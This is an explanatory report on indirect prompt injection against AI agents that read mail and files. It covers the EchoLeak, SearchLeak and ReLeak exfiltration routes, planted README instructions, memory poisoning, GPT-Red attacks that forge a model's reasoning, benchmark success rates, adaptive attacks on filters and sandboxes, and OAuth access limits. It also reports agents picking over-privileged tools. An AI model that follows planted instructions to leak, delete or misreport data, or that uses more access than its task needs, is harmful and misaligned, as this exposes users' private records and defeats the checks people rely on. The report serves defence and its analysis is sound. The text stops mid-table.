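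EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that became public in June 2025, sent out stolen data in a request for an image. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but not those written in an alternative format. The browser would still have refused to load an image from the attacker's site, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams address on the list of permitted sites that would fetch any other address given to it. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server. An earlier version went through Microsoft's SharePoint and worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version needed only an ordinary question to Copilot, which is why Ravia calls it a "zero-click" attack.

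The email program Superhuman had a similar weakness. The researchers who found it, cited in Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, report that a user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail. One planted email then led the assistant to submit content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from Google's documents site, which also hosts Google Forms, so a request for an image could send data to a form in the web address. The company treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

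SearchLeak combined this kind of detour with a timing flaw. Copilot converted any image code in its answer into harmless plain text, but only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the conversion. The request went to Bing, which Microsoft permitted, and Bing's image search then requested the attacker's address from its own servers. In Taler's demonstration, the stolen text was the subject line of an email that contained a security code. Such a code could help an attacker take over another account. Taler says the same method could reach anything the employee could open, including meeting notes and salary files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it.

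On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as successors to EchoLeak. In each one, the email can sit unread in the inbox until an ordinary request leads Copilot to retrieve it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data left:

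| How the data left | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|
| Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server | 15 November |
| Copilot saved an Office or PDF file with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link | 11 November |
| Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server | 17 September |

The image attack used Bing again, months after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. The file attack is perhaps the most worrying for someone with a medical claim, because a spreadsheet of expenses is the kind of file they would ask the agent to save. An automatic process can send the data while the file is in the user's own storage.

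The code attack defeated a stronger kind of protection. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have no network connection. Microsoft's documentation described this block, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), but the researchers got around it. A sandbox with no working route out would have stopped the attack, so the fault was in the product's implementation and doesn't refute Willison's argument. Users can't test that implementation themselves, so they have to rely on the vendor's description.

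Faisal notes that each ability Copilot gained, such as displaying images, writing files and running code, became another way for data to leak. Searching for these routes may also be getting easier. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that Cato used AI agents to probe Copilot for weaknesses and refine the attacks. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### What an attacker can do without a way out

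Blocking every way an agent can send data out would prevent the theft, but hidden instructions could still make the agent do other damage. An agent that can change files can also delete them, so a planted email could get it to delete the user's receipts. Having the agent move files to the bin instead of permanently deleting them would make this less serious, but only if the user notices before the bin empties.

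The attacker can also change what the agent reports. The planted invoice could lead it to leave out a clinic, inflate a total or say that the insurer has rejected the claim. The attacker can cause these errors even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to communicate externally. Such errors can also lead the user to leak data. If the agent's draft gives a false address for the insurer and the user approves the draft, the bank statements go to the attacker, and a harness that blocks only automatic sending would not prevent this.

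### Instructions that look like ordinary guidance

The planted text can be visible and ordinary. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harmful instruction appears in a README file, which explains how to install software. An agent installing software has to follow this file, much as an agent preparing a claim has to follow the insurer's guide.

Kao and colleagues collected 500 README files from GitHub, 100 for each of five programming languages. They added instructions to transfer a private file, phrased as routine setup steps, and checked that the additions fitted the surrounding text. The agent they tested ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could use files, a command line and the network. In each of three runs, they tested it on a random sample of 200 files. They counted an attack as successful only if private data reached an outside server, so a wrong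 file or a failed upload did not count.

The attacks succeeded in up to 85% of cases. The programming language and the position of the instruction in the file made little difference. Direct commands worked best. The agent often skipped milder suggestions because it treated them as optional. Placing the instruction on a page that the README linked to also worked well, but the success rate generally fell when the agent had to follow more than two links.

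How the file was sent mattered more than where the instruction was placed. In a smaller test with seven trials per condition, the agent uploaded the private file in six trials when the instruction was in the README itself, and in all seven when it was one or two links away. It emailed the file in only one or two of seven trials, however many links there were. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky, but not uploads. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to matter for the medical claim, where an agent that hesitates to email a bank statement to a stranger might still upload it to a fake claims website.

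Claude Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Kao and colleagues also tested four other models in a simulation, with 150 trials each, and these models followed the planted instructions in 46% to 79% of cases. The simulation counted an attack as successful when the model called a function that would have leaked data, even though no data left the system, so these figures are not comparable with the 85%.

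Fifteen people each reviewed three of the files and suggested ways to make them clearer. None of them identified the planted instruction as a threat either, although about 7% of the reviews expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate. The researchers did not mention security, so the result doesn't show how many attacks a suspicious reader would catch. The participants were more like someone who skims an insurer's guide to check that the agent has the right forms.

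### Planted memories

A planted instruction normally loses its effect when the session ends, unless the agent writes something to its memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use a single email to plant a false fact or preference there. For example, the email might lead the agent to record that the user's insurer has a new address for claims. Months later, when the user asks the agent to file a claim, it could send the claim to the attacker even though the original email is no longer in its context.

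Memory therefore lets an attacker meet Willison's three conditions across separate sessions. The agent reads the untrusted email in one session, then reads and sends the private documents in another. A harness that checks for all three conditions within a single session would miss this attack unless it also recorded where each memory came from.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 108 cases. In each case, the agent processes an inbox on a working mail server, where a malicious email meant to plant a false memory sits among ordinary messages. The agent then gets a question in a new session that the false memory should affect. An attack succeeds only if the agent stores the memory, doesn't reveal this to the user and later acts on it. This is a stricter test than checking whether a false entry appears in a file.

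The attacker in the study gets one attempt and can't see the victim's agent, question it or revise the email after sending it. The researchers instead trained a model to write such emails by practising on a local copy of a typical agent, rewarding emails that changed the agent's memory without being mentioned in its reply. In 56 cases kept out of training, the attack succeeded in 49 (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 40 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6.

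These models are much newer than the one in the README study, but the result still depends on how people use their agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user sees the agent's replies but doesn't follow its tool calls or regularly inspect its memory. This is realistic for an agent that checks mail in the background and contacts the user only when something seems urgent. Inspecting the memory would help with agents that keep it in readable files, as OpenClaw does, but it would help less with the commercial products that Jarin and colleagues audited, which stored facts that their memory lists did not show.

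TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis researchers made Copilot leak sensitive data by combining a malicious link with planted memories, a technique called memory poisoning. Microsoft patched the flaw, known as CoSnitch, on its servers.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of the named attacks on Copilot and Superhuman came from security researchers. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. A copy of Microsoft's advisory in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists SearchLeak as not exploited, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used ReLeak. Vendors can search their own records for signs of an attack, so these statements are some evidence that no real attacks occurred. But victims have no reason to report an attack if the answer on their screen looks normal.

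Google looked for real prompt injection attacks by searching Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. It first searched the text for phrases common in prompt injections. Most matches were harmless, because many articles about prompt injection quote examples. Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results.

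Most of the real injections Google found were pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. Only a small number aimed to steal data, and these were crude. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work.

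The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of pages behind the increase, so it doesn't establish how common such attacks are. Google also searched only public pages, and only for familiar phrases. The search missed most social media and did not cover what attackers send to private mailboxes. Google published these findings on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint reported its own evidence of such attacks the same week.

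Criminals have since shown signs of interest in email as well. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

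*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that closely resembles the planted invoice. On 22 October, the company Sublime Security observed emails containing false invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. The visible text was an ordinary fraud, with a discount that was about to expire. The emails also contained an instruction for AI agents, hidden in white one-pixel text and in special characters that most programs don't display.

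These emails show that criminals are trying the method on real inboxes, but they don't show that any theft succeeded. To show that, an investigator would need evidence that an agent followed the instruction and that data then reached the attacker. For the ReLeak image attack, Nexo Causal suggests comparing the outside emails that arrived, the assistant's searches, any image addresses in its answers and the browser's requests to other sites. Someone using a personal agent at home is unlikely to have all of these records.

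## How well model training and filters resist hidden instructions

Once the planted invoice has reached the agent's context, AI companies have three defenses to try to prevent the theft. They train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, filter what the agent reads, and check what it is about to do. All three rely on a model's judgment, so any of them can fail, and researchers measure how often they do.

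### Training, probes and action classifiers

The training teaches the model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by its source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy with the system's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool results last. The model learns to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. An email reaches the model as a tool result, so a line in it asking for bank statements should have no authority when the user asked only for a claim.

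This works only if the model detects the conflict. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a successful attack that presents adding an outsider to a company's Slack workspace as a step the agent must finish before it can do what the user asked. In the medical claim, the planted invoice could say that the insurer accepts claims only after an identity check at a certain web address. A model may comply because it is working to finish the claim.

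Filters inspect the text separately. In many of its products, Anthropic runs prompt injection probes, which check each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that resembles a planted instruction. A hidden paragraph telling AI agents to forward bank statements should be easy to flag. A note that resembles routine office policy is harder to catch. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, a commercial filter missed one that said company policy required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to stop this note would also block a lot of genuine office mail, including many insurers' lists of requirements.

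An action classifier checks each tool call the model proposes and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The wording of the email matters less here, because the classifier checks the action itself, such as sending twelve bank statements to an unknown address. It is less reliable when the harmful action, such as an upload to a fake claims website, resembles the proper one.

Anthropic combines probes and an action classifier in a setting called auto mode, which also replaces many requests for the user's approval. *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Claude Opus 5, says that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If their failures were independent, two filters that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But an ordinary-looking instruction that leads to an ordinary-looking action could get past both for the same reason, so their combined miss rate may be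 higher.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can learn to recognise those attacks but stay vulnerable to others. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to invent new attacks. They started from GPT-5.5 and used self-play, in which the model competed against a range of defending models that were learning at the same time.

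Each round starts from an ordinary task, such as one that requires the defending model to read a user's Gmail. The software chooses one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting private data sent out. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defending model and revises it based on the result. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the software checks that the attack stays within the chosen place and runs the task with the attack inserted. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defending model earns one if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task, because a model rewarded for resistance alone could score well by ignoring every email.

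As the defending models improve, GPT-Red's old attacks stop earning rewards, so it has to find new ones. Early in training, it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it forged search results containing text that imitated the defending model's reasoning, including a made-up policy. The defending model mistook this text for its own reasoning and ran the attacker's command. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help once the model has misidentified the source. In a chat version of this attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts, while GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

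GPT-Red can also make images. In one exercise, it produced a coffee-shop receipt with an address for receiving stolen data, printed as if it were a normal part of the receipt. Someone with a cloud drive full of photographed pharmacy receipts would be unlikely to notice it.

OpenAI used roughly as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of a recent GPT-5 model. To test whether training on weaker attacks helps against stronger ones, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some types of task, including agentic coding, from training and used them for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in scenarios from a 2025 competition, fewer than 4% of attempts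 succeeded. All the attacks that people had written for that competition failed.

These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would resist an attacker that learned elsewhere. Practice in a simulation can also be enough for an attacker to beat a real system. After testing messages on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50. It did this by including false data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

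### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition held in late 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time.

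Each scenario had a harmless user task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action the attacker tried to make the agent take. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker controls a marketing email and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the action, and a model judged whether the final answer revealed the attack. An attack that worked but left a clue for the user usually didn't count as a success.

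Attackers' success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of difficult science questions, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. If that is right, users can't assume that a stronger model will protect their documents better unless its developer has worked specifically on resisting hidden instructions.

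An attacker often doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. But attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

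The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute percentages, which don't show how often a real planted invoice would succeed. Participants saw the conversation before they wrote their text and knew which action they had to cause, while a criminal has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. But the rates also count inexperienced participants' failed drafts as attempts, which lowers them.

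### The newer benchmark and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

For a later benchmark, Gray Swan and its partners wrote 28 new scenarios and collected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic published the results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20.0%.

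If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The last column of the table applies this formula to 15 attempts. The bottom two rows come from an enlarged version of the benchmark in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September.

| Model | Scenarios | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if independent |
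|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |

The formula overestimates every result. For the Claude models, rounding of the small single-attempt rates could explain much of the difference, but it can't explain a gap as large as Sol's. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 31% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest, a single attempt would succeed 3.1% of the time on average, as it does against Sol. Fifteen attempts would almost always succeed in the vulnerable tenth, so the total would be about 10% instead of the 38% the formula predicts. Sol's 20.0% lies between these two figures.

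Someone with a medical claim therefore faces either more or less risk than the average suggests, and has no way to know which. If their task resembles a scenario in which the model resists, repeated attacks add little risk, but if it resembles a vulnerable one, a few planted emails may be enough for an attack to succeed.

Opus 5's rate in the table more than doubles between July and September, but the benchmark also changed, so the increase doesn't show that the model got worse. The September version had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. It was also the first to include a feature of the finished product that lets a safety classifier for dangerous topics hand a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

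Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Even so, the gap is wide. The best model from another company in September was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The September figures don't apply to these models' successors, which include Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2.

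Most of Fable 5.1's remaining failures occurred when the agent operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts in these scenarios, and never succeeded when the agent used tools that return text. If this holds outside the benchmark, having the agent prepare an insurance claim through mail and drive connectors is safer than having it file one by clicking through the insurer's website.

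### With the filters switched on

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a browser, using the software of its Claude Cowork agent. Professional testers supplied attacks for 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. With auto mode on, none did. Attacks on the older Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode, so most of that model's protection came from the filters.

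The Decoder's optimistically titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The test doesn't fully support that title. Attacks could have a small success rate and still fail in all 129 scenarios, and they may not have been designed for Opus 5. Anthropic said in September that testers had developed the browser attacks in that month's card against Claude Opus 4.7, then reused them on later models. The July test also compared the bare model with auto mode. Cowork always runs the probes, but users who haven't turned on auto mode don't have the action classifier, and Anthropic gave no figure for the probes without the classifier.

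The coding tests used an attacker that improves with practice. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, combines search with reinforcement learning and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The results for Opus 5 (with its extended reasoning switched on) changed greatly between the two system cards:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Scenarios broken, without and with probes |
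|---|---|---|
| July, earlier attacker | 0.56% and 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| September, earlier attacker | 2.68% and 0.39% | 27 and 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% and 18.21% | 40 and 40 of 40 |

The rise between the first two rows probably occurred because a classifier meant to prevent cyberattacks handed requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to deceive. In the September test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests and 95% of Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1's published rate of 9.26% in that test therefore mostly reflects Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The handover should matter less for a medical claim, since fewer than one in ten of Fable 5.1's requests outside coding were handed over in the Gray Swan benchmark.

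The stronger attacker in the last row trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The probes still blocked about four-fifths of its successful attacks, but in every scenario at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded. Fable 5.1 did somewhat better, with attacks succeeding in 38 of the 40 scenarios without probes and 36 with them. Anthropic calls this a stress test that strongly favours the attacker, which had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. A criminal can't practise 200 times on a stranger's mailbox, but can buy access to the same agent and practise on a mailbox filled with invented invoices.

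### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Before any of these models existed, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had warned about testing defences with fixed attacks. They examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model produce harmful content. For most of these, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team chose and tuned attacks for each defence, the success rate was above 90% against most of them.

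Several of the defences are simple versions of what companies use now. One method marks text in the prompt so the model can tell trusted parts from untrusted ones, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks from a common benchmark succeeded against these two methods as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

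A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still tries to make the same tool call, the instruction for that call must have come from the documents. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker did know and added a line telling the agent to behave innocently if it had been asked for a summary.

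More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences. As a group, they succeeded in every scenario the researchers used to compare them with an automated attacker, which succeeded in 69% of them.

These percentages may not apply to the agents of late 2026. The researchers had large computing budgets, and when they attacked the filters they could see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't. They also tested most defences one at a time and on older models. They still recommend filters as a useful but limited part of a defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks. The lasting lesson for testing is that one attack's failure doesn't show that different attacks would fail too, even though a developer who has trained a model on similar attacks will see many of them fail.

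Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, found the same pattern in recent models. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 test cases with simulated shopping, programming and everyday tasks. Its standard attack never worked on GPT-6 Luna or Gemini 3.6 Flash. They then trained a small open model to write attacks, first against GPT-5 nano, an older OpenAI model, and then against two versions of GPT-5.6. They tested the trained attacker on GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, neither of which it had trained against. It succeeded against GPT-6 Luna in 21.4% of single attempts and in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 6.6% and 21.8%.

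The attacker had practised on GPT-5.6 Terra, and succeeded against it in 18.3% of single attempts and in 45.0% of cases within ten attempts. If attempts were independent, the ten-attempt figure would have been about 87%, so successes were concentrated in certain cases here as well. Terra belongs to the family that trained on GPT-Red's attacks and had resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition. It was still vulnerable to this different automated attacker, which university researchers built with far less computing power than OpenAI has.

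The researchers ran these experiments in simulations, on models they accessed through public APIs, so the results don't show how the same attacks would affect a finished product with its own probes and action classifiers. Yin and colleagues' main results also don't include any Claude models, so they don't show whether Anthropic's lead in the Gray Swan benchmark would hold against this attacker.

### Is a small failure rate small enough?

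The case that the risk is manageable is stronger than it was a year ago. To succeed, an attack has to reach the agent, get the model to follow its instructions, evade a probe and lead to an action that the classifier allows. Real attackers don't know the user's request, and each failed attempt gives the provider a chance to notice them. The injections that companies have found on public websites and in real mail have mostly been crude, and training and filters stop crude injections best.

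Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low rate of obeying hidden instructions is a real risk when agents process thousands of outside texts a day. Suppose a criminal emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to a million people whose agents all read it. If each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the expected number of thefts is 2,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. Filters would lower that number, and refining the email against the same product beforehand would raise it.

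When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The outcomes for different users of a model are therefore unlikely to be independent, and a single malicious email will probably either fail against almost all of them or work against a large share. A provider should find it easier to detect many thefts in a short period than the same number spread over time, and it can update the filter for every user at once, though this comes too late for the first victims.

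Willison's objection, that a defence which worked once may fail on the next run, applies even to very good test results. Programmers don't accept a defence against SQL injection that works 99% of the time, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. People accept imperfect spam filters, but a missed spam message seldom exposes private documents such as bank statements.

For someone filing an ordinary medical claim, the most likely danger is a mass mailing, and a recent model with probes and an action classifier probably stops most of those. The evidence is much less reassuring for people a skilled attacker has reason to single out, such as a company's financial controller. The risk could also rise quickly for everyone. In September, after Gray Swan improved the attacker, Opus 5's failure rate without probes rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues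 therefore call for defences outside the model that limit what an agent can do after an attack has fooled it.

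## How access control limits what an agent can reach

The oldest defence outside the model is access control, the rules that determine which data and actions a program can use. If an agent doesn't have permission to open the bank statements, the planted invoice can't trick it into leaking them, and it can't attach them to the claim by mistake. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its present task needs. This is hard to follow with mail and file services, because engineers designed their permissions for people and for apps whose needs don't change from task to task.

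### How a connector gets its access

A connector usually gets its access token through a login and approval process that follows a standard called OAuth 2.0. When the user connects Gmail, the agent's software requests specific scopes, which are fixed permissions such as reading or sending mail, and a consent screen shows them to the user. If the user agrees, Google issues the token and a list of the scopes it carries. Gmail then refuses any request outside those scopes. This check runs on Google's servers, so a hidden instruction that changes the model's behavior has no effect on it.

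Google's access tokens last at most an hour by default (Alvi, 2021, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*). Software that needs access for longer also gets a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. OAuth doesn't specify when refresh tokens expire (Watson, 2026, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*). *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) lists events that ended a Google refresh token, including the user revoking the app's access, a password change if the token covered Gmail, and six months without use. An agent that checks the mailbox daily would never leave its token unused for that long. The one-hour limit therefore does little to restrict the agent, although it limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token.

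### Why finding a few receipts takes the whole mailbox

Google publishes the full list of Gmail scopes. These four matter most for the medical claim:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Seeing labels and headers, but not the text of messages |
| gmail.readonly | Reading all messages and settings |
| gmail.send | Sending mail |
| gmail.modify | Reading, writing and sending mail, but not deleting it permanently at once |

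None of Gmail's permission scopes limits access by sender, label or date. A few apply only while the user is working with an add-on inside Gmail, so they don't suit an agent that searches on its own. To read a few dozen receipts, such an agent needs permission to read every message in the account.

Agents often ask for more than read access. ChatGPT requests gmail.modify, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). Claude's consent screen also mentions sending email. Anthropic says Claude asks before it sends, replies or forwards, unless the user has turned on auto mode or an organisation has changed the default. But this safeguard is in Anthropic's software, not in the access token, so Gmail would accept the message whether or not the user had approved it.

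Cloud drives offer somewhat more choice. Google's *Class DriveService.Scope* lists one scope for all of a user's Drive files and another for only the specific files they use with the app. The second would suit the pharmacy receipts, but the user would have to pick them out first, which is part of the job they wanted to delegate. Browser agents, by contrast, can see more than they need. *AC4A* (2026) notes that an agent that opens a web calendar to check one appointment gets the entire page, including all the other entries.

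*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes would not solve this. A scope covers a type of action, such as transferring money, while a user's request concerns a particular action, such as transferring $100 to Bob. Services can't define a scope in advance for every combination of amount and recipient. Some details are also unknown when the user consents, such as the total of a claim whose receipts the agent still has to find.

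### The confused deputy

A program can use a valid permission on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and when a user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to change the file, and it didn't check whether the compiler was acting for a user who had no such permission.

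An agent with access to bank statements can be tricked into misusing the user's authority, like the compiler in the confused deputy problem. For example, an attacker can plant an invoice containing instructions that tell the agent which file to send. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise explains that a valid token proves that a request comes from a known program, but not that the operation fits the current task or recipient.

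Hardy's remedy is the capability, which combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. The user could then have passed the compiler only a file that they were already allowed to change. Similarly, a file name in an email would give an agent no access to the file. But capabilities protect only the files that the task doesn't need. An agent preparing the claim is rightly allowed to open the bank statements, and a planted instruction can still cause it to send them to the wrong recipient.

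### What each restriction removes and what it leaves

Read-only access prevents the agent from deleting receipts, sending mail or giving an outsider permission to open a folder. The agent can still read everything and leak it another way, such as in a web address. The person also has to send the claim themselves, but for many people that is worthwhile because sending one email takes a minute and finding the receipts takes hours.

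Limits by folder, sender and date would protect privacy the most. An agent that can open only this year's mail from the dentist, the pharmacy, the physiotherapist and the insurer can't disclose a friend's letter from three years ago. Since Gmail has no such scope, a developer has to build the limit into the harness or into a program between the agent and Gmail. The token still grants broad access, so a thief who steals it can ignore the limit. An attacker who has broken into the dentist's account can still reach the agent. If the daughter's therapist is a permitted sender, the agent can open the confidential note as well as the bill.

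Short-lived tokens issued for one task would stop access from accumulating, so permission given for a trip in October would be gone by December. Watson's proposal, a working draft of the internet standards body IETF, would have services tell an app how long the user's permission lasts. In his example, the user grants ten days of access and the app has to renew its token at least every seven. A token renewed on day seven lasts only three days, and then the app has to ask the user again. Watson thinks fear of interrupting apps may have discouraged services from offering time limits, and an agent that watches the mailbox in the background is one of the apps that would be affected. Expiry also doesn't prevent an attack during the task or delete what the agent has already copied into the chat or its memory.

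A user can keep most of their mail out of an agent's reach by connecting a separate account. For example, they could forward medical bills to a new mailbox through the year and connect only that one. Strangers may still write to the new address, and the claim will lack any bill the user forgot to forward. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* describes a related setup for teams, in which a beta product called Claude Tag connects with its own credential instead of a person's. Claude can then use the connection in any channel where the team has switched it on. This could create a new confused deputy if a colleague can ask Claude about a document they don't have permission to open.

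With a local index, a program on the user's computer searches the documents and gives the model only the matching passages. The provider receives those passages, but not the emails an agent would have opened and discarded. An attacker can still get a planted invoice to the model by writing it to match the search. Short passages can also cause mistakes, for example if the index returns the amount of a clinic's bill but not the line saying the clinic refunded it.

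A sandbox without network access stops code the agent runs from sending files out, which is useful when the agent writes a small program to add up a year of card payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that apply similar limits elsewhere, including one that intercepts a browser's web requests and another that confines the programs that supply an agent's tools. Such controls can catch transfers that a check on tool calls would miss. But if the mail connector is outside the sandbox, the agent can email whatever the sandboxed program produced. The protection also depends on the vendor building the sandbox properly, as the ReLeak attack on Copilot's sandbox showed.

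An agent given a narrow tool may still use a broader one if both are available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. If a read-only mail connector is enough for the task, the harness should remove the agent's access to the full connector.

### A grant for one claim

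A task-scoped grant combines several of these restrictions and ends with the errand. For the medical claim, it could look like this:

| Part of the grant | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
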